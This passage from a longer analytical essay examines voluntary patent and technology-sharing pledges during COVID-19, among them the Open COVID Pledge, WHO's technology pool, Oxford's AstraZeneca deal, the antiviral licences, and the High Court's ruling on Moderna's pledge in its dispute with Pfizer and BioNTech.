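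|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs | Low | Low to medium |
| Diagnostic tests | Low | Medium |
| Medical equipment | Low to medium | Medium |
| Protective equipment | Medium | Medium |
| Digital technology | High | High |

Contreras helped design the pledge and calls these ratings subjective. They measure how much firms pledged, not how much of it was useful. The low ratings are more convincing than the high ones because he had no reason to understate the pledge's success.

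Contreras attributes the pattern to money. A company that expects large sales of a COVID-19 vaccine has a strong reason not to help its competitors, and patents matter more in the drug industry than in computing. Drug companies also raised concerns about the safety of products made under open licences. The main vaccine contribution came from RaDVaC, a group with ties to Harvard Medical School that published designs for a vaccine people could make and take themselves. Contreras calls it disappointing that no major research institution pledged its biomedical inventions.

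The digital patents were closer to the pledgors' own fields, but not always closer to the epidemic. Microsoft pledged a patent on using machine learning to design vaccine mixtures, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise pledged patents on handling data from cryo-electron microscopes, which are used to study the structure of viruses. Uber pledged a patent on a way for drivers to choose routes by safety.

Users also had to find the relevant patents. Antonelli, Leone and Ricci (2021), in *Exploring the Open COVID Pledge in the fight against COVID-19*, found that the website showcased 22 patents from nine organisations, and that 12 of the patents fell into two classes, computing and electronic communication. They also analysed the companies' public statements with text-analysis software and found them broad and very similar to one another, so the statements gave users little help. Contreras answers that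 users didn't need to search, because if an owner has pledged all its patents, it doesn't matter which one covers a product. That holds for IBM's patents but is less true for firms that pledged only some of theirs, as the organisers acknowledge several did.

### Japan, the universities and Medtronic

The Japanese Open COVID-19 Declaration was larger on paper. Two business executives and a Kyoto University professor organised it, and 47 companies had joined by 7 May 2020, according to the Open COVID Pledge's list of *Complementary Efforts*. More than 100 organisations eventually pledged nearly a million patents. Unlike the American pledge, it attracted medical companies, including the drug maker Teijin and the COVID-19 testing providers LSI Medience and SRL.

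It covered only activities whose "sole purpose" was to stop the spread of COVID-19. Critics worried about how a court would read that phrase. For example, an air filter that removes the coronavirus also removes other germs, so it might not qualify. The word "solely" in the Open COVID licences raises a similar doubt.

Signatories could change the terms, and 18 had done so by late May 2020. Some required users to tell them what they were doing and which patents they meant to use. Fujitsu (2020) excluded copyright and set its declaration to end a year after WHO declared the pandemic over or on 1 January 2023, whichever was earlier. It expired four months before the standard declaration. Fujitsu had also pledged about 40,000 patents and applications under the Open COVID Pledge, so the Japanese and American totals overlap and can't be added together.

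Harvard, MIT and Stanford chose a different design, also on 7 April 2020. Their framework, which 21 more institutions had joined by January 2021, offered free, non-exclusive licences, but the university and the user had to sign each one. In return, users had to distribute their products widely and at low cost until shortly after the pandemic. The Open COVID organisers refused conditions of this kind. A price condition protects patients from high prices on products made with free patents, but gives manufacturers less reason to take the licence. Neither approach has a record of users that would show which worked better.

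Medtronic's ventilator licence of 30 March 2020 guaranteed a longer term. It was to last until the WHO emergency ended or until a fixed date in late 2024, whichever was later. (Contreras gives the date as 1 October in his text and 1 December in his tables.) A workshop that invested in making ventilators in 2020 could therefore count on at least four years of permission from Medtronic, but less than three from a firm using version 1.1 of the Open COVID licence, where the fixed date was a maximum. Medtronic also released the design files. Many open-source ventilator projects later appeared around the world, though this does not show that they used Medtronic's files.

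### Pledges under pressure

AbbVie and Fortress Investments, the owner of Labrador, made their promises within days of a threat. On 18 March 2020 Israel's health minister allowed the import of generic copies of Kaletra, AbbVie's HIV drug, to treat COVID-19. This was a compulsory licence, a government order that lets others make or import a patented product without the owner's consent. Two days later AbbVie announced that it would no longer enforce its Kaletra patents anywhere in the world. Contreras suggests that AbbVie may have hoped to deter other governments from issuing similar orders. About half a dozen countries did issue them for COVID-19 technology.

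Fortress faced bad publicity instead. Eight days after suing over test equipment, it offered free licences for COVID-19 tests. By the time each company promised anything, refusing meant losing either reputation or control of the patent. The promises are therefore little evidence of what either company would have given up unprompted.

Pressure did not always lead firms to pledge their patents. On 1 April 2020 Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, urged 3M to license its more than 400 patents on N95 respirators as its "patriotic duty". Contreras does not mention any pledge from 3M, which casts some doubt on his view that firms had pledged enough patents for others to make respirators without much risk of a lawsuit.

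### After the licences ended

There is no sign that any company extended its Open COVID licence beyond 1 January 2023, although version 1.1 allowed it. The newest item on the Open COVID Pledge's news page is the April 2021 announcement that American University was taking over from Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes standard copyright licences. In April 2024 the website still invited organisations to make the pledge, with no notice that two of its three standard licences had expired. It was still online in July 2026.

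In a smaller pledge, the University of South Florida let anyone 3D-print its nasal swab for non-commercial purposes until 15 April 2021. The files are no longer online, though the university may supply them on request, according to *3D Printing, Intellectual Property Rights and Medical Emergencies*.

Contreras reports no lawsuit over a patent pledged through the Open COVID Pledge in an account published nearly two years after the licences expired. On this evidence, nobody retracted the pledge before it expired. It is less certain whether anyone used the pledged patents, because the standard licences did not require users to report. The organisers only encouraged users to share what they were doing, so that others would join in. No published account names a manufacturer that relied on a pledged corporate patent.

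Some companies may have hesitated to accept the pledged licences. In April 2020 the law firm Troutman warned clients, in *Open COVID Pledge and Free Licensing Opportunities*, that the legal effect of some terms was unclear and that they should think carefully before accepting. A manufacturer may have preferred to negotiate an ordinary licence, which would not end on a fixed date in the middle of production.

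### The Eco-Patent Commons

IBM had tried something similar with environmental technology in January 2008, when it launched the Eco-Patent Commons with Nokia, Sony and the postal equipment maker Pitney Bowes. Members promised irrevocably not to enforce the patents they contributed against anyone whose use of them helped the environment. Membership was free. Thirteen companies contributed 248 patents covering 94 inventions, but none joined after 2011, and the organisation closed in 2016.

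The commons failed in its main aim, which was to spread the technology. Researchers matched the pledged patents with others from the same years, fields and patent offices, and counted how often later patents cited each group. Inventors had cited the pledged patents less than the others even before the pledge, and the pledge did not change this. Ten inventors whose own patents cited a pledged one answered a short survey. All ten worked for member companies, and none had known that the patent was free to use. The sample is tiny, but if the members' own inventors did not know this, outsiders are unlikely to have known more.

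A count of citations may miss some use, because it can't detect a factory that used a pledged process but never filed a patent of its own. However, interviews with people at seven member companies support the poor result. The companies had no way of tracking use, because the organisers had decided that making users register or report would put them off. The website sorted the patents by company instead of by technology and contained some wrong patent numbers. Three interviewees did not know that the commons had closed more than a year before.

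The companies had deliberately chosen patents that were not central to their business. Nokia's was for turning old mobile phones into calculators, and Pitney Bowes offered a design for scales that survive overloading. By July 2017 about 82% of the pledged patents and applications were no longer active. Owners had stopped paying the renewal fees on 38%, another 26% had reached the end of their term, and the rest had been rejected by patent offices or withdrawn by their owners. Users lost nothing, since anyone can use an invention once its patent has lapsed, but the figures suggest that many owners saw little value in what they had given away.

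The commons was also meant to help poorer countries, but its members held no patents in low-income countries, so companies there had always been free to use the inventions. Those companies lacked the training and technical help to do so, which the pledge did not provide.

### Did the pledges make a difference?

In Contreras's optimistic reading, a pledge matters because it gives companies freedom to operate, meaning that they can make a product with little risk of an infringement suit. If enough of the large patent owners in a field promise not to sue, a small company can start work on a contact-tracing app without hiring lawyers to search through thousands of patents, even though some risk remains. A count of licences or users would miss this benefit, because a company can benefit without knowing about the pledge.

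On a sceptical reading, companies gave away patents they would never have enforced. Intel kept its chips out of its licence, most vaccine makers did not join, and nobody has identified a user. No pledgor sued, but that is consistent with both this reading and the more favourable one.

Contreras describes suits by Labrador and Swirlate, which made no products of their own; by AbCellera, against a rival maker of antibody-discovery equipment; and by Moderna, which had made a separate pledge. None of them is among the Open COVID pledgors he names. The companies that makers of COVID-19 products had most reason to fear apparently did not join, which makes the sceptical reading more likely for the pledge as a whole. The optimistic reading is strongest for digital technology, where many of the largest patent owners joined and a new company might have infringed their patents without realising it.

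Patent pledges can have an effect when the owner gains from other people's use. In June 2014 Tesla announced that it would not sue anyone who used its technology in good faith, which many observers saw as an attempt to speed up the building of electric vehicles and charging equipment. In *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation*, Wang (2025) applied a difference-in-differences design to patent and company data from 2009 to 2019 and found that the pledge increased the technological similarity of inventions associated with Tesla's. This suggests that other inventors moved towards Tesla's technology, though it does not prove that they used it. Tesla had a commercial reason to want imitators, whereas IBM gained very little if someone adopted its recyclable packaging.

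Contreras hopes that patent owners who saw no harm come of the Open COVID Pledge will join more readily in the next epidemic. That may be right for technology companies, which risked little in 2020 and would risk little again. There is less reason to expect it of vaccine makers. They largely stayed out to protect the money they expected to earn, so the pledge could not have reassured them about losing it.

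## Permission to use a technology versus handing over know-how

Even if the main vaccine makers had joined the Open COVID Pledge, few other companies could have made their vaccines. A promise not to sue is enough only for someone who already knows how to make the product. In March 2020, for example, two engineers in Brescia, Italy, used a desktop 3D printer to make replacement valves for more than 100 ventilators at a local hospital. Early reports claimed that the ventilator's manufacturer had threatened to sue them, but Contreras, in *Voluntary Intellectual Property Pledges and COVID-19*, finds it unclear whether the threat or the patents existed. The engineers already knew how to make the valves, so they needed at most permission.

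A vaccine manufacturer needs far more than permission to use a patent. A patent doesn't have to contain all the information needed to produce millions of identical doses, such as how to keep cells growing in a large tank or test each batch. Companies often keep those details as trade secrets. A generic drug maker can usually win approval for a pill by showing that the body absorbs it the same way as the original. Most vaccines, whose quality depends heavily on the manufacturing process, have no equally quick test, so a newcomer that invents its own process may have to run its own clinical trials.

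A developer can shorten the work of learning to use its technology by teaching the licensee. When Spain's National Research Council, CSIC, licensed a vaccine prototype in 2023, the agreement included plant visits, training and direct assistance, according to MLO's *WHO initiative signs new licensing agreements on COVID-19 technologies* (2023). Governments can't easily order this kind of help. Israel could override AbbVie's patents on Kaletra, and members of the World Trade Organization later made it easier to export vaccines produced under compulsory licences, but neither step required a company to explain its process.

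Know-how was one of several things in short supply. Abbott's *Intellectual Property (IP) and Technology Transfer for COVID-19 Vaccines*, a 2023 study of ten developers for WIPO, reaches no conclusion on whether waiving patents and trade secrets would have produced vaccines sooner. New manufacturers might still have lacked raw materials, approved factories or trained staff. Manufacturing problems delayed AstraZeneca even though it had help from its vaccine's inventors.

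### WHO's technology pool

In March 2020, Costa Rica's president and health minister asked WHO to pool the rights to technologies for detecting, preventing and treating COVID-19. Medicines Law & Policy, a group of legal experts, dates the proposal to 23 March and reports that nearly 100 public health organisations and experts endorsed it four days later. WHO launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool, or C-TAP, on 29 May. It was more ambitious than a patent pledge because it was meant to collect know-how and data as well as patents.

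In WHO's *Solidarity Call to Action*, the pool's founding text, WHO and Costa Rica asked owners of COVID-19 technology to license it worldwide and non-exclusively, or not to enforce their rights during the pandemic. They also asked owners to share the knowledge and data other manufacturers would need. All of this was voluntary. Governments were to help by setting conditions on access and price when they funded research.

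The text names 37 countries that joined Costa Rica. They do not include the United States, Britain, Germany, China or Russia, where the developers of the most widely used vaccines were based. Those governments were also paying for much of the work, so they were best placed to insist on sharing. Devex's *WHO and Costa Rica launch COVID-19 Technology Access Pool* noted at the time that many key players were missing.

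Contributions came slowly, and mostly from public institutes. A WHO press release that allAfrica carried in 2023 counts only two contributors during the height of the pandemic:

- CSIC licensed a test for antibodies to the virus.
- The US National Institutes of Health licensed 11 technologies in May 2022, according to Medicines Patent Pool (2022). One was the stabilised spike protein, a version of the virus's surface protein that authorised vaccines already used.

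In August 2023, Medigen of Taiwan became the first private company to license a COVID-19 vaccine through the WHO. CSIC licensed a vaccine prototype at the same time, and the University of Chile licensed a technology. Medicines Patent Pool (2023) reports that all three owners agreed to provide the necessary know-how. By that time, just over three million doses of Medigen's vaccine had reached seven countries, or roughly one in every 5,000 of the 15 billion doses that Abbott estimates manufacturers delivered worldwide in the first three years. The WHO had ended its COVID-19 emergency almost four months before the agreement. Health Policy Watch's *WHO secures first COVID-19 vaccine licence from private pharmaceutical company* called the agreement "welcome but underwhelming".

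By WHO's count, the pool had gathered 6 licences covering 15 technologies when WHO announced its successor in January 2024. Biotech Africa, which was developing CSIC's antibody test, was the only manufacturer known to have taken up one of the licences by August 2023. The pool did not increase the supply of vaccines while they were scarce.

### Why vaccine makers stayed out

The large vaccine makers had never promised to join the pool, so they broke no promise by staying out. Some of their reasons are clear from their statements and from how governments paid them, but others have to be inferred.

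AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told a newspaper in May 2020 that without protection for intellectual property "there is no incentive for anybody to innovate". KFF Health News' *They Pledged to Donate Rights to Their COVID Vaccine* quotes him and describes how little the companies needed the pool. The US government gave Moderna nearly $1 billion to develop its vaccine and agreed to pay another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. A licence on the pool's terms would have let other manufacturers sell in the same rich countries, where Moderna was considering prices of up to $37 a dose for smaller orders.

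Know-how can also be worth more than the product it was developed for. The vaccine scientist Margaret Liu told KFF Health News that Moderna would benefit enormously even if it sold its vaccine at a loss, because public money had helped to validate its technology for future products. A company that taught rivals how to make one mRNA vaccine would also be helping them develop the next one.

Funders could have required companies to share, but they gave up some of their influence early. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research, at first asked its grantees for transparent accounts and for the right to take over a project if the developer failed to deliver. Drug companies objected to letting an outside body set prices, and CEPI removed most references to price from its policy. It said its commitment to equitable access had not changed.

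### The successor programme and the Pandemic Agreement

The new scheme is called the Health Technology Access Programme, or HTAP. Under HTAP, WHO chooses technologies and then looks for partners to develop, teach and produce them, whereas under C-TAP it mostly waited for owners to come forward. WHO describes two main lines of work. The first passes on the rights, know-how and materials for rapid tests from SD Biosensor, a South Korean company. Medicines Patent Pool (2024) announced the company's contribution in C-TAP's last month. The second began during the pandemic and teaches manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries to make mRNA vaccines. Their factories are meant to make products for local diseases such as dengue between emergencies and to switch quickly when a new emergency begins.

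WHO's description, as of May 2026, counts 15 mRNA manufacturers. Medicines Patent Pool's *Statement at the 158th session of the Executive Board* (2026) counts 16, in a programme with 15 participating countries. In July 2025 WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, a public health body that negotiates drug licences, signed a new memorandum on working together. HTAP is a more convincing successor to C-TAP than most successors in this history, because it has staff, funders and trainees. But WHO lists no technology in it from the developers of the main COVID-19 vaccines.

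Governments have not made sharing compulsory either. Abbott reports that in 2023 WHO's members were discussing a pandemic treaty under which governments would promote technology-sharing conditions in their funding agreements. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, mentions such conditions as one measure governments may use. But it provides for technology transfer only "as mutually agreed", so an owner can still refuse. Countries also could not sign the agreement until they had adopted a separate annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits from them.

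### Oxford and AstraZeneca

Oxford made its promise in April 2020, before the pool existed. Under Oxford University Innovation's *Expedited access for COVID-19 related IP*, the "default approach" was to offer non-exclusive, royalty-free licences for products sold at or near cost, for the duration of the pandemic as defined by WHO. The university could use a different approach where it could not otherwise achieve "global deployment at scale".

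In slides reproduced in UIDP's *Partnering at Pace in a Global Health Emergency* (2021), Oxford's research office recalls a request from people who wanted no profit but needed to start the next day. Oxford was already discussing an exclusive licence with another party. It gave the new group non-exclusive access and told the other party that its licence would also be non-exclusive, but cheaper. Oxford then wrote the policy because it expected more such requests.

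Oxford dropped this approach for the vaccine within days. Garrison (2020), in *How the ‘Oxford’ Covid-19 vaccine became the ‘AstraZeneca’ Covid-19 vaccine*, reconstructs what happened from public documents. Until late April the Jenner Institute, Oxford's vaccine research centre, was building a network of manufacturers in which nobody had exclusive marketing rights. Its director, Adrian Hill, said then that he did not believe in exclusive licences during a pandemic. On 30 April Oxford and its spin-out company Vaccitech announced an outline agreement with AstraZeneca, which later described its licence as exclusive. Contreras dates the decision to August 2020, which seems too late, though KFF Health News published its criticism that month.

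Bill Gates told reporters in June that his foundation, a large funder of vaccine work, had urged Oxford to "team up" with a company. Ken Shadlen, an expert on drug patents at the London School of Economics, thought AstraZeneca might have demanded exclusive rights in return.

Critics objected to the secrecy of the deal as much as to its exclusivity. Doctors Without Borders complained that AstraZeneca's no-profit promise let it charge 20% above cost and declare the pandemic over as early as July 2021. Oxford's own policy had left it to WHO to decide when the pandemic was over. Outsiders could not check the terms because several clauses of the published licence were blacked out. Transparency campaigners in a KEI webinar (2022) could find no definition of the "pandemic period" in the clauses that were visible.

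The defence depends on the number of doses. Garrison reports that the first network aimed to make millions of doses in 2020 and up to hundreds of millions in 2021. By the end of August 2020, AstraZeneca expected its own network to supply almost three billion by some point in 2021, apparently at a non-profit price. The Serum Institute of India was to make a billion of these for low- and middle-income countries. Some of AstraZeneca's agreements with manufacturers reportedly included transferring know-how. The Jenner Institute had 28 lead scientists working on many diseases, and it is hard to see how they could have trained and coordinated factories on several continents by themselves. Oxford may also not have been free to act alone, since Vaccitech said it owned the underlying technology jointly with the university.

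The three billion was a target, and the Indian government later restricted exports, which cut the Serum Institute's deliveries to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. The defence is a stronger argument for choosing a large company than for giving it exclusive rights. Garrison calls AstraZeneca's involvement "arguably" very positive, but still wanted the company to offer extra non-exclusive licences, ideally through WHO's pool.

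The exception in Oxford's policy also makes it hard to say that the university broke its word. People who relied on the headline promise were disappointed, but Oxford could plausibly argue that it needed AstraZeneca to deploy the vaccine at scale. The low price probably came more from contracts than from the policy. Abbott finds that AstraZeneca had an obligation to charge affordable prices, including through its Gates-funded arrangement with the Serum Institute, and considers the case the study's clearest sign that funders gain by setting such conditions.

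### Negotiated licences for antiviral drugs

Drug companies were much more willing to share technology when they could choose the countries. Gilead signed its first five remdesivir licences in May 2020, while campaigners were urging governments to override its patents, and later had nine licensees. The licences came with manufacturing technology and were free until the WHO emergency ended or regulators approved another COVID-19 drug or a vaccine, so the free period could have ended as early as December 2020.

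Other companies went through the Medicines Patent Pool, which Unitaid, a global health agency, set up in 2010 to widen access to HIV drugs. The Pool negotiates a licence with the patent owner, publishes it and passes the rights on to generic manufacturers it has assessed. For the three COVID-19 antivirals, it received applications from 207 manufacturers in 37 countries.

| Drug | Owner and route | Generic manufacturers | Countries covered |
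|---|---|---|---|
| Remdesivir | Gilead, directly | 9 | 127 |
| Molnupiravir | Merck, through the Medicines Patent Pool | 27, and 9 with direct licences | 106 |
| Nirmatrelvir with ritonavir | Pfizer, through the Medicines Patent Pool | 36 | 95 |
| Ensitrelvir | Shionogi, through the Medicines Patent Pool | 7 | 117 |

The countries covered by the Medicines Patent Pool's licences hold 56% of the world's population but few of the owners' most profitable markets. C-TAP asked for worldwide licences, which may be the main reason it got so few. The negotiated licences also dealt better with the end of the emergency. Those from the Medicines Patent Pool were royalty-free until then, after which manufacturers generally owed 5% on public-sector sales and 10% on private sales. A company that had built a production line could therefore keep using it, whereas permission under the Open COVID licences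 ended.

Manufacturers did not always want the know-how that the drugs' owners offered. Only 18% of the molnupiravir manufacturers took the confidential technical package, compared with 80% for Pfizer's drug. Part of the explanation may be that molnupiravir is easier to make. For a simple pill, permission may be nearly all that an experienced generic company needs. Manufacturers that took a package could also sell only in the countries named in the licence, even if the drug had no patent elsewhere.

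Even these manufacturers needed samples of the original pills from the owners to prove that their versions matched. They could not buy the samples on the open market, and customs delays held up some deliveries. Still, the first generic version of Pfizer's drug passed WHO's quality assessment about a year after regulators had approved the original, compared with more than three years in the best earlier cases, for HIV drugs. Demand was low, however, because vaccines had been available for over a year and many poorer countries did little testing.

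### Compound libraries

On 25 March 2020, drug companies made the promise that came closest to research sharing between direct rivals. According to the Gates Foundation's *Life Sciences Companies Commit Expertise and Assets to the Fight Against COVID-19* (2020), 15 companies agreed to share their "proprietary libraries of molecular compounds" with the COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator, a research fund the foundation had just launched with Wellcome and Mastercard. The companies included Pfizer, Novartis, GSK, Sanofi, Gilead and Johnson & Johnson. A library is a firm's collection of molecules that it can test against a new disease, and the promise covered molecules that already had some data on safety and activity. Promising molecules could move to trials within two months.

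The announcement gave no end date. The companies would share their collections with the Accelerator, which would arrange the testing. The announcement did not mention giving the companies access to one another's collections, so a firm could take part without showing its own to a competitor.

Little public evidence shows what the companies handed over. The COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator's website repeats the promise without giving results. The Gates Foundation supplied 15,000 molecules for a large screen at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, but BioVox's *Gates Foundation commissions large coronavirus study from KU Leuven* traces these to the Scripps research institute in California. The companies may have kept the promise by delivering samples without publicity, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

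Two other efforts left more of a record. The COVID R&D Alliance began with a conference call between research heads in March 2020 and grew to more than 20 companies, which helped to screen over 4,500 compounds. Elliott Levy, a former Amgen executive, said in BioPharm International's *Industry Consortiums Work to Tackle COVID-19* (2021) that sharing findings saved members from duplicating one another's work. Almost none of the existing drugs they tested worked, so companies gave up little by sharing the results, though these were still useful to a rival about to run the same test. The alliance led to INTREPID, which launched in 2023 to prepare antivirals for future pandemics. According to IFPMA's *INTREPID Alliance*, its registry of compound libraries draws on what owners have already disclosed publicly.

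CARE, a European consortium of 38 universities, institutes and companies, went further. It ran from April 2020 to March 2025 with €75.8 million, half from the European Union and half from industry and its partners. Six of the 15 companies in the Gates announcement were members. According to the consortium's *From Crisis to Innovation*, the partners first screened about 20,000 molecules, some from company libraries, and found none fit for clinical development. They then screened over 1.5 million more and found several promising families of compounds, but never reached their goal of clinical trials.

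CARE's members were fulfilling a contract with a budget and an end date. The contract also paid for a legal team and data managers, and it provided for regular meetings between firms that normally compete. The companies in the March announcement may have been just as sincere, but the announcement didn't assign anyone to send the samples or report the results.

A patent pledge takes little staff time. Once AbbVie stopped enforcing its Kaletra patents, its scientists didn't have to do anything else to keep the pledge. Sharing know-how takes the time of the engineers and scientists who understand the process, and in 2020 their employers needed them to help make the companies' own products.

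## Moderna's patent pledge and whether a public promise binds

Moderna's pledge was as easy to carry out as AbbVie's, but it could cost far more because it protected the makers of competing COVID-19 vaccines. One of those vaccines, Pfizer and BioNTech's Comirnaty, reportedly brought in more than $75 billion between the start of 2021 and mid-2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…* (2024). The dispute reached the High Court in London, where a judge had to decide whether a company can take back a promise made to the whole world.

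### From the pledge to the lawsuits

On 8 October 2020 Moderna, an American company that had not yet brought a product to market, acknowledged in a public statement that other COVID-19 vaccines in development "may use Moderna patented technologies". It promised not to sue other makers of COVID-19 vaccines over its patents "while the pandemic continues", and offered to license the patents for the period afterwards. The statement ended with a long disclaimer, of the kind American listed companies attach to press releases, that statements about the future were "neither promises nor guarantees".

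The most obvious beneficiaries were Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Like Moderna, they were developing a vaccine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. They had agreed in July to supply Britain with 30 million doses and hoped to make up to 1.3 billion by the end of 2021. They learned of the pledge around when Moderna published it, but never told Moderna that they were acting on it.

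On 7 March 2022 Moderna said, in what it called an update, that it would now "never" enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies manufacturing in or for 92 low- and middle-income countries, provided the vaccines were solely for use there. It said supply was no longer a barrier to access in all other countries. It expected companies there to respect its intellectual property and offered them licences on "commercially reasonable terms". Stéphane Bancel, Moderna's chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that with plenty of vaccine available he did not understand why the company should not "get rewarded for the things we invented".

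Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in Massachusetts on 26 August 2022, according to Kilpatrick's *COVID-19 Vaccine Patent War* (2025), and also brought cases in Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland and Britain. On 23 September, Pfizer and BioNTech asked the High Court in London to revoke two of Moderna's patents, and Moderna sued them there for infringement three days later. Moderna sought money but did not try to take their vaccine off the market, according to the UK Judiciary's *Judgment Summary Mr Justice Meade Moderna v Pfizer* (2024).

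### What the High Court had to decide

In the High Court of Justice case *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Meade ruled on the patents and Mr Justice Richards ruled on the pledge, both on 2 July 2024.

Under British law, nobody infringes a patent by doing something the owner has consented to. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge gave them consent until WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023. They said Moderna could not withdraw it earlier because the pledge had created a contract under the law of Massachusetts, where Moderna has its headquarters, and because Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law. Moderna replied that it had never given them consent, and that any consent had ended in July 2021 or, at the latest, with the update.

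The two sides agreed on nearly all the facts, and the only witnesses were four experts on American law. Pfizer and BioNTech did not claim that they had relied on the pledge, acted on it or been induced by it in making their vaccine, and this concession hurt them at almost every later step.

### Whom the pledge covered, and until when

Moderna said the pledge did not apply to these two companies because they had always insisted that they were using their own technology, they had started work before the pledge, and Moderna's patents had evidently not stopped them. Richards rejected all three points. Manufacturers often cannot be certain whether they are infringing a patent, so a promise not to sue is useful even to one that believes it is not infringing. Moderna knew that other vaccines were in development, yet it excluded nobody. Richards therefore read the pledge as covering anyone making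 vaccines to combat the pandemic.

The end date was harder to settle. Moderna argued that the pandemic ended in each country as soon as vaccine supply stopped limiting access there. Britain would have reached that point by July 2021, when its vaccine administrators were throwing away surplus doses. Richards called a country-by-country end to a pandemic "a contradiction in terms". He added that no vaccine had been authorised in Europe or the United States when Moderna made the pledge, so a reader at the time would not have assumed that ample supply would end the pandemic, since the vaccines might have worked badly or people might have refused them.

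Pfizer and BioNTech's date had a different weakness, because Moderna's pledge did not mention the WHO emergency. Richards concluded that the wording gave no clear end at all, since it contained no "algorithm" for working out the date. This was a practical problem for a company that makes and sells vaccines every day and needs to know when its output starts to infringe. Richards preferred 5 May 2023, which at least marked the end of a worldwide problem, but he did not have to choose a date because he found that Moderna had already withdrawn its consent by then.

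### The paragraph for investors

That finding came largely from the warning at the end of the statement. Companies include such warnings because of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a US law that protects them from shareholders' lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. To qualify, a company has to identify its "forward-looking statements" and add meaningful cautions about them.

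Richards accepted that the paragraph was largely boilerplate, standard wording that companies reuse. But he thought a reasonable vaccine manufacturer would read it and see that it covered Moderna's pledge not to enforce its patents. The manufacturer would understand that Moderna could change its mind and enforce the patents even during the pandemic. It would also understand that, until Moderna did so, readers had no promise or guarantee and should not place "undue reliance" on what the company had said.

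Pfizer and BioNTech objected that the paragraph was meant only for investors. They gave the example of someone who had bought Moderna shares expecting royalties from poorer countries, and could not sue when the company gave them up in 2022. Richards was not persuaded, partly because all their examples involved Moderna changing its mind.

They had a better argument about the pledge's purpose. Moderna had said it wanted to remove barriers to making vaccines, but a promise it could drop at any time would remove very few, because a manufacturer would still worry about being sued after paying for a factory. Moderna called this argument a sleight of hand, coming from two companies that had not relied on the pledge themselves. Richards thought the question was fair, since Moderna had addressed the whole world, but he answered that the pledge still had some value. It alerted manufacturers that Moderna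 would probably agree if they asked for a binding promise not to sue during the pandemic and a licence afterwards. Such a contract could also fix the end date.

A pledge is attractive mainly because nobody has to negotiate. On Richards's reading, a careful manufacturer had to negotiate anyway, so the pledge had only modest value.

Richards relied on the same reading to reject Pfizer and BioNTech's objections to the update. They pointed out that Moderna had not declared the pandemic over, and that a company does not normally cancel a promise by "updating" it. Richards held that Moderna was free to change its mind whether or not the pandemic was over. He found "update" accurate enough, because Moderna had extended its promise for 92 countries and withdrawn it only for the rest.

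### Why there was no contract

If the pledge had created a contract, Moderna could not have withdrawn its consent before the contract ended. Under Massachusetts law, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and "consideration", which means something given in exchange. Usually both sides make promises, but in a unilateral contract only one side does, and the other accepts by doing what the first side asked for. An advertised reward for a lost watch is an offer of this kind. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna had offered not to sue anyone who made COVID-19 vaccines, and that they had accepted by making them.

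Richards found that Moderna had made no offer, because a company that describes its statements as "neither promises nor guarantees" has not shown that it intends to be bound by them. The missing end date supported this conclusion, since leaving an important term open can suggest that no contract is being offered.

In case he was wrong about the offer, he also considered acceptance, on which the two experts in Massachusetts law disagreed. A former chief justice of the state's highest court, called by Pfizer and BioNTech, thought that a person accepts simply by doing the requested act while knowing of the offer. Moderna's expert, Timothy Murray, who writes a standard work on American contract law, thought that the circumstances could show otherwise. The legal commentaries they discussed contain some helpful examples:

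- A friend of a criminal knows about a reward and gives information to ease his own conscience and take revenge for a beating. He is entitled to the reward even though he did not do it for the money.
- Another friend knows about the reward, but the police trick him into giving the information while he is trying to clear himself. He gets nothing.
- A person who finds a watch and returns it may be claiming the reward or may just be honest, so a judge has to look at the surrounding facts.

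Richards preferred Murray's view. Because Pfizer and BioNTech had made vaccines while knowing of the pledge, he presumed they had accepted it, but he found the facts clearly rebutted the presumption. They were already making vaccines and had signed contracts to deliver them before Moderna published the pledge, so anyone watching would have concluded they would make them regardless. For the same reasons, he also found that they had given nothing in exchange for the promise.

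This part of the ruling is open to doubt because an English judge was predicting what the highest court in Massachusetts would decide, and American scholars have long disagreed about how much a person's private intentions matter on this question. A Massachusetts court might find acceptance more readily, though Pfizer and BioNTech would still have to deal with the warning paragraph.

### Waiver, reliance and ordinary consent

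A party waives a right when it knowingly and deliberately gives it up. Waiver was an attractive argument for Pfizer and BioNTech because, under US federal law, the party that benefits does not have to show that it relied on the waiver, and the party that gave up the right cannot revoke it. Their expert Kathleen O'Malley, a former judge of the US appeals court that hears patent cases, said that an owner could waive a patent for a limited period.

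A company that wants to hold a patent owner to an informal promise normally turns to implied licence or estoppel, a rule that stops people from going back on a statement when someone else has acted on it. Both require some form of reliance. Moderna's expert Donald Chisum, who wrote the leading treatise on American patent law, worried that companies could avoid proving reliance if a temporary promise not to sue also counted as a waiver.

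Neither side could find an American case that settled the matter. Richards agreed with Chisum that the pledge was not a waiver. A US appeals court had once described a waived right as "gone beyond recall", whereas Moderna's rights were due to return when the pandemic ended. Richards called the pledge "at most a temporary forbearance to sue".

He added two findings in case the pledge was a waiver after all. First, Moderna could retract it at any time before Pfizer and BioNTech had materially changed their position in reliance on it, and had to tell them but did not have to give reasonable notice. Second, a waiver under US law would be a defence only in American courts, so it could not make consent irrevocable in Britain.

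Pfizer and BioNTech had also pleaded implied licence and estoppel, but they dropped both before the trial and relied on consent in its ordinary sense. On this they partly succeeded. Moderna argued that it had not consented to anything in Britain because it had not mentioned the country or its patent law. Richards disagreed, reasoning that an owner can enforce a patent only by suing, so an owner that announces it will not sue is consenting to others using the invention, even without a contract.

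But consent without a contract can be withdrawn. Richards concluded that Pfizer and BioNTech had "non-contractual consent" from 8 October 2020 until 7 March 2022, and that Moderna did not have to give them time to stop.

### Seventeen months of consent

The three possible end dates make a large difference to how long the pledge lasted in Britain.

| Who proposed the date | What ended the consent | Date | Time since the pledge |
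|---|---|---|---|
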